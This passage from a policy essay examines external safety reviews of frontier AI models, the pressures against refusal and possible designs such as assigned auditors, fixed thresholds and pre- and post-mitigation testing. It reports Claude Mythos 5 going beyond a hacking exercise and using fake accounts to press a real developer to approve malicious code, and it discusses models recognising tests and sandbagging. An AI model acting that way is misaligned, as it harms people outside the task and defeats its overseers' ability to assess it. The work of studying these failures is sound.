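Outside reviews may give companies cover, because people who hear that outsiders tested a model may assume that they approved it. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 affair gives this worry some support. It quotes CAISI's high opinion of the safeguards, but readers can't check what CAISI tested, how long it had or whether it added any reservations. METR's verdicts are also easy to shorten. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) fairly summarizes the October review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. A company's press office could repeat only the part about low risk.

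Evaluators could do more lasting damage if they made lawmakers think that nobody needed the power to refuse. The evidence for this is mixed. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. But a draft bill it shared with Congress later leaked. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better but defended its overall record. None of this shows that METR's work influenced the bill, or that Congress would have passed a stricter law without it.

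The evaluators' best reply is what they have published. Without METR, the public would not know that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, that its argument about automated research fell short even after revision, or that its monitoring was weaker than it looked. Reviewers can also confirm claims that a company can't credibly make about itself. In October 2025, METR confirmed that Anthropic's redactions were small, that the public report marked each one, and that the reasons given for them were sound. Anthropic makes a related argument for embedded evaluators. It can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

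Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science of auditing AI models is less advanced than both the hopes for auditing and the arguments about it assume. An auditor can check a company's accounts because there are settled rules for keeping them, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on the existing tests only because it was trained to. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards.

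Doubtful tests weaken the critics' case as well as the companies'. If METR had a veto, it would still have the same tests, and might refuse safe models or pass dangerous ones. The Fable 5 order showed the risk of giving a gatekeeper the power to refuse before anyone has agreed on what deserves refusal. Irene Solaiman, who runs policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

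But better science would not answer Gyges's main objection. Even a reviewer with perfect tests could only tell Anthropic that a model was dangerous, and Anthropic could then release it, redact the evidence and end the reviewer's access. Doing so would bring bad publicity, and perhaps lawsuits or staff departures, so the threat of publication gives the reviewer some leverage. We don't know how much, because METR has never concluded in these reviews that the risk from one of Anthropic's models was high.

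## What the pressures predict for AI reviews and which designs could counter them

All the pressures that make other gatekeepers reluctant to refuse also apply to AI reviews, and most are stronger there than in the fields where researchers have measured them.

### How strong each pressure is

Unlike a doctoral supervisor, who has to guess what the examiners will object to, an AI company runs its own tests during training and can correct many of the faults they reveal before anyone decides on a release. This self-selection should be strong, so a company could have strict standards and still refuse almost nothing. But training may stop a fault from showing up in the tests without correcting it. AI companies are also less likely than drug developers to withdraw weak candidates before review, because a company that has paid to train a frontier model has a strong reason to release it in some form.

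Passing with fixes is especially tempting for an AI company, which can add a filter within weeks, tighten it after release and switch the model off if the filter fails. In the earlier example, a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false refusal. A company that believes its safeguards leave only 5% of the harm would refuse only models that are at least 66% likely to be dangerous. If the safeguards actually leave half of the harm, it should refuse models that are at least about 17% likely to be dangerous. The share of harm that will remain is hard to estimate in advance, because it depends on how hard people will try to get past the safeguards and what methods they will invent.

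A hospital supervisor who fails a trainee risks an appeal, but an outside reviewer who condemns a model may lose access to the developer's next one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this could discourage reviewers from reporting what they find. There are only a few leading developers, so losing one matters more to a reviewer than losing a customer does to a garage. But the public would probably trace a disaster to the model that caused it and ask who had tested that model. The pressure to pass a model should therefore be weaker for spectacular dangers than for diffuse ones, such as a slight increase in fraud.

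In Chile, the choice of inspector seemed to matter more than who paid, and AI developers have even more choice than Chilean drivers, who could pick a lenient station but had to visit one. A developer can often avoid a particular reviewer altogether. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) might not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to use outside evaluators, but only if they can find qualified ones.

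Reviewers also rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues, while certifying an aircraft takes months. Developers sometimes update a model during the tests, which can make the earlier results useless. Approval is the default, as it is for American patents.

### Predictions that could fail

If these pressures shape AI reviews, the record should develop in the ways listed below. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but they let readers tell whether a prediction has failed.

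| Prediction | What would refute it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Companies will release most models that reach a danger threshold, with added safeguards | Companies permanently withhold more than a quarter of such models |
| Refusals will take the form of delays or restricted access | Companies announce that they have abandoned three or more finished frontier models as too dangerous |
| Companies will revise thresholds as their models approach them | Most thresholds that models reach have stood unchanged for at least a year |
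| Outside reviewers' criticism will sharpen while their verdicts stay favourable | The criticism becomes milder, or reviewers rate several released models as unacceptably dangerous |
| Outsiders will prompt most reversals after release | Developers' own tests prompt most reversals |

Anyone making these predictions now already knows the cases of 2025 and 2026, so agreement with those cases is only weak support.

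There is little evidence on passing with safeguards. Of the five cases of serious doubt described earlier, only Claude Opus 4 was a plain conditional pass. Claude Fable 5 adds two more conditional passes, one for its release and one for its return. But all of these cases attracted unusual attention, so they can't show what normally happens when a model reaches a threshold.

So far, refusals have taken the predicted form of delays or limited releases. According to the dates in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026), the public waited only nine weeks for a safeguarded model of the same class as Claude Mythos. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first, and both of Anthropic's decisions in November were postponements. No company in the documented cases announced that it had scrapped a finished model. Companies have little reason to announce this,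 so the prediction covers only what they make public.

Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research twice in 2026 before reaching it in November. Its August Risk Report also lists an updated threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons. One innocent explanation is that a vague definition causes no trouble until a model comes close to it. Anthropic also later announced that it had reached the revised research threshold, so the revisions did not keep it below that threshold. The change that made refusal less likely came in February, when Anthropic weakened its commitment to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards.

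METR's reviews of Anthropic fit the prediction about criticism and verdicts, but the comparison over time is loose. Anthropic described the first report METR reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for possible future obligations, so METR may have judged it more gently than later ones. Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 counts against the prediction. Apollo gave that advice while Anthropic could still retrain the model, whereas METR's reviews appeared after the models were in public use. Reviewers may find it easier to object when the developer can still act on the objection with little effort.

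Outsiders prompted the three best-documented reversals. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, and Amazon's report led the government to force Fable 5 off the market. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the third, in which Anthropic dropped hidden limits on Fable 5's abilities the day after its release because AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". This reversal corrected too much restriction rather than too little. But the public record probably overstates the share of reversals that outsiders prompt, because the press doesn't cover a developer that quietly tightens a filter after its own tests.

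Most reviews would also be favourable if frontier models were safe. But reviewers should then find less to criticise as developers gained experience, and outsiders should seldom discover faults the review had missed. The predictions about criticism and reversals are therefore the best way to tell the two explanations apart.

### What a test of an AI model cannot show

A car inspector can measure a tyre and know that the tread is deep enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that an AI model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

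Drug trials can miss side effects too, but the FDA can estimate from a trial's size roughly how common a missed side effect could be. If none of 3,000 patients has a stroke, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Nobody has a similar way to estimate how much better a model might do with tools that don't exist yet.

Barnett and Thiergart think that missing some of a model's abilities matters less for misuse, because testers only have to find more than an attacker could. Testers can have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safeguards. But a misaligned model acting on its own could use abilities that no tester had discovered.

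Such a model might also recognise a test and behave well while it lasted. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without any intelligence, using software that detected emissions tests and cut the fumes during them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* how much less informative this can make a test. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it never misbehaves.

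If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random 1% of the time, a clean record on 1,000 tests would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that could always recognise a test would pass all 1,000, so the chance would still be 50%. Imperfect recognition would weaken the evidence almost as much. If the assistant failed to recognise only 1% of the tests, the company would in effect have run ten tests, and the chance would drop only to about 47%.

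Reviewers already disagree about this. In August 2026, AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models.

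Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models were better trained or had detected that they were being tested. The fix worked if training made the difference, but if the models had detected the tests, the fault may still be there and has become harder to find.

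A developer can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards with further training, so a conditional pass would prevent almost none of the harm from a dangerous model. In the earlier example, the developer should refuse to publish any model with more than about a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same threshold that would apply without conditional passes.

### An audit with planted flaws

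The GAO tested ethics boards by sending them a fake study. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise with AI models. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid abilities by doing worse on some tests than they could. A second team of three or four people then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

After 160 hours of work, the auditors had caught one of the two flawed models, missed the other and wrongly judged all three sound models to be flawed. Another 80 hours and permission to train the models helped them find the flawed model they had missed. They still judged only two of the five correctly, while someone who declared all five sound without looking at them would have been right about three.

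The results don't give a reliable error rate, because the study had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. The flaws may also have been unusually hard to find, since the team that planted them was trying to defeat the auditors. Accidental flaws might be easier to spot, but a dishonest developer could also plant flaws and try to hide them.

The auditors' most useful technique was to train a model briefly on correct answers. A single example was enough to bring out the full ability of the flawed models. The training sometimes improved the sound models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This weakness isn't very serious for a release decision, because the gatekeeper mainly needs to know what the model can do. But somebody has to supply the correct answers, so the technique can't reveal abilities beyond those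 of human experts, as Barnett and Thiergart point out.

A regulator could use the same method to grade reviewers, by sending each one a mix of sound and flawed models and publishing how many each judged correctly. The mix should include sound models because a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The GAO's test had this weakness because the investigators sent out only a bad study.

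### Reviewers that the developer does not choose

The strongest evidence for any of the designs comes from the Gujarat trial of assigned auditors paid from a central pool. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors independently, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and payment by insurers. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best.

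The cost would be modest. CAISI, the main US government tester, needs an estimated $84 million a year. If the five developers that have agreements with it split that equally, each would pay about $17 million.

Developers may be less willing to give up control over who reviews them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the law require a qualified third party to test the most powerful models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If developers could choose among the authorised organisations, the system would resemble New York's licensed garages, which passed more cars where they had more competitors.

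Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, one of the signatories, says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. That condition is sensible, but a company that invites its own evaluators can still favour lenient ones. The closest thing to a trial of a common reviewer is METR's pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026, all of which had volunteered.

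### Fixed thresholds and refusal by default

If a company fixes a threshold and its consequence in advance, an employee who wants to stop a release doesn't have to win the argument that Thiokol's engineers lost. The evidence for this design comes from histories of disasters, not from experiments, so its effect is hard to measure. AI reviews could make more use of it, because the criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even the length of Anthropic's training delay depends on whether the company is satisfied with its own progress.

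A rule written too early can be wrong, and Amodei argues that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024, before the dangers were clear, would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. One compromise would be to let companies revise a threshold but apply the new version only to models whose training starts afterwards. A company could then correct a badly defined threshold, but couldn't change it to spare a model that was about to reach it.

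The default matters most when reviewers run out of time. Amodei compares his proposal to aircraft certification, where a plane can't carry passengers until the regulator approves it. But the detailed version lets the government block a model it has determined to be unacceptably dangerous. Under this wording, a model could apparently be released even if the testers hadn't finished.

Refusal by default would remove the advantage that developers gain from giving reviewers too little time, but it would also delay good models whenever the reviewers were slow. The law could limit this delay by setting a deadline. For example, reviewers could have six weeks from the day they received the final model and the data they had asked for, and the period would start again if the developer changed the model. Reviewers who couldn't approve the model by the deadline would have to name the evidence they still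 needed. The developer would then have a reason to provide everything early.

### Testing the model and its safeguards separately

When a company approves a model with fixes, it relies on an estimate of how much harm will remain. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should therefore test each model with and without its safeguards.

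For example, suppose testers give novices a harmless task that is about as difficult as making a weapon. Of every 100 novices, one succeeds without AI, 40 succeed with the unprotected model and four succeed with the version the company wants to release. The unprotected model adds 39 successes and the release version adds three, so the safeguards leave about 8% of the added danger. That figure is a minimum, because attackers will have longer than the testers to look for ways around the safeguards.

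*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, shows what reviewers can miss if they use only one kind of test. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each answered 70–75% of a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reviewers who tested only knowledge would have rated the two models equally dangerous. If they had tested only compliance, they would have rated o1 the same as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered only 45% of the chemistry questions and so had less to reveal if someone got past its safeguards.

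As of early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards, while Anthropic had published only results without them and Google only results with them. Outside reviewers have since done both kinds of test. AISI ran Mythos 5 without its usual filters, and CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. CAISI's work is the nearest AI equivalent to an inspector checking a car's new brakes before it leaves.

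The main drawback is that somebody could steal an unprotected model or the details of a dangerous test. Bowen and colleagues therefore propose that companies disclose the full results to approved government bodies and publish less.

### Staged release and a public record

Some faults appear only once many people use a model. Releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, lets a company find these faults while it can still limit the damage. However, most users have to wait while selected organisations get an advantage. Accelerated drug approval is a similar arrangement, and it can work badly if a failed test doesn't lead promptly to withdrawal, as happened with Makena, which was on the market for 12 years.

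AI companies haven't yet solved that problem. Under its proposed scale for rating safeguard breaches, Anthropic would start on a fix as soon as it confirmed a breach of the most severe kind, but the proposal doesn't specify when it would withdraw the model. A firmer rule might require a company to suspend a model if it couldn't block, within three days, a method that got the model to answer a whole class of dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, nobody had found such a method for Fable 5 by the end of June. Amazon's technique was narrower, so it wouldn't have led to a suspension under this rule.

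Favourable reviews could also expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, so that a conclusion lapses when an assumption no longer holds. The October verdict of Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the limits of Anthropic's models, so it would lapse as soon as the company had a substantially more capable model, and Anthropic could no longer quote the verdict.

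Outsiders still could not calculate a refusal rate unless companies also reported their delays and refusals. The US surveillance court, for example, looks much less like a rubber stamp when its statistics include proposed applications. An AI register could record when each model entered its safety review, who reviewed it, what they recommended and what the company did. If a developer blocked a reviewer's report, there would then be a visible gap in the register.

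The register wouldn't need technical details, so it should impose little burden. Developers might avoid embarrassing entries by asking for an informal opinion first and dropping the model before the official review, as drug companies have done in Canada. The register should therefore start with the first safety test of a fully trained model rather than with a formal application.

### Objections to a stronger gate

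There may not be enough qualified people to do all this. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Assigning reviewers at random achieves little if only one organisation can run a particular test. Some safeguards for independence would worsen the shortage, including the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between AI companies and auditors. The shortage is a good reason to start by rechecking a small sample of the developer's own tests, which takes fewer people than a full review.

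Rivals who don't take part are a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. American law could bar a foreign company from selling access to an untested model in the US, but it couldn't easily stop people from downloading weights published elsewhere. If a rival's equally dangerous model is already available, refusing another one prevents less harm. However, most of the designs would delay a developer by only weeks, so it wouldn't lose its whole lead. The designs would also bind its American rivals, the competitors most likely to overtake it in that time.

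Secrecy makes any outside review harder to trust. METR reported in November that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, so readers could not assume that another expert would have reached the same conclusion. Publishing all of this evidence would help attackers or competitors. But a reviewer could send the full report to the developer's board and to a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases. The developer could then keep its secrets from the public but could not suppress an unfavourable verdict.

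Stronger gates would also refuse some good models. Suppose that one model in 20 has a hidden dangerous ability, and that a test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 30% of the others. Of 200 models, the test would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and 57 of the 190 sound ones. If every flagged model were refused, about six in seven refusals would be mistaken. Refusing them all would still be right if no fix were available and a false pass did nine times as much harm as a false refusal. Refusal would then be worthwhile whenever a model's chance of being dangerous was above 10%, and about 14% of the flagged models would be dangerous. This holds only if a mistaken refusal does fairly little harm, so a flagged model should get further tests, not a permanent ban.

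A government could also abuse the power to refuse. Amodei wants to confine it to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would need a right of appeal, but if only they could appeal, reviewers, like the hospital supervisor, would have to defend every fail but never a pass. A second team should therefore re-examine a random sample of passes, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so that reviewers know they may have to defend a pass too.
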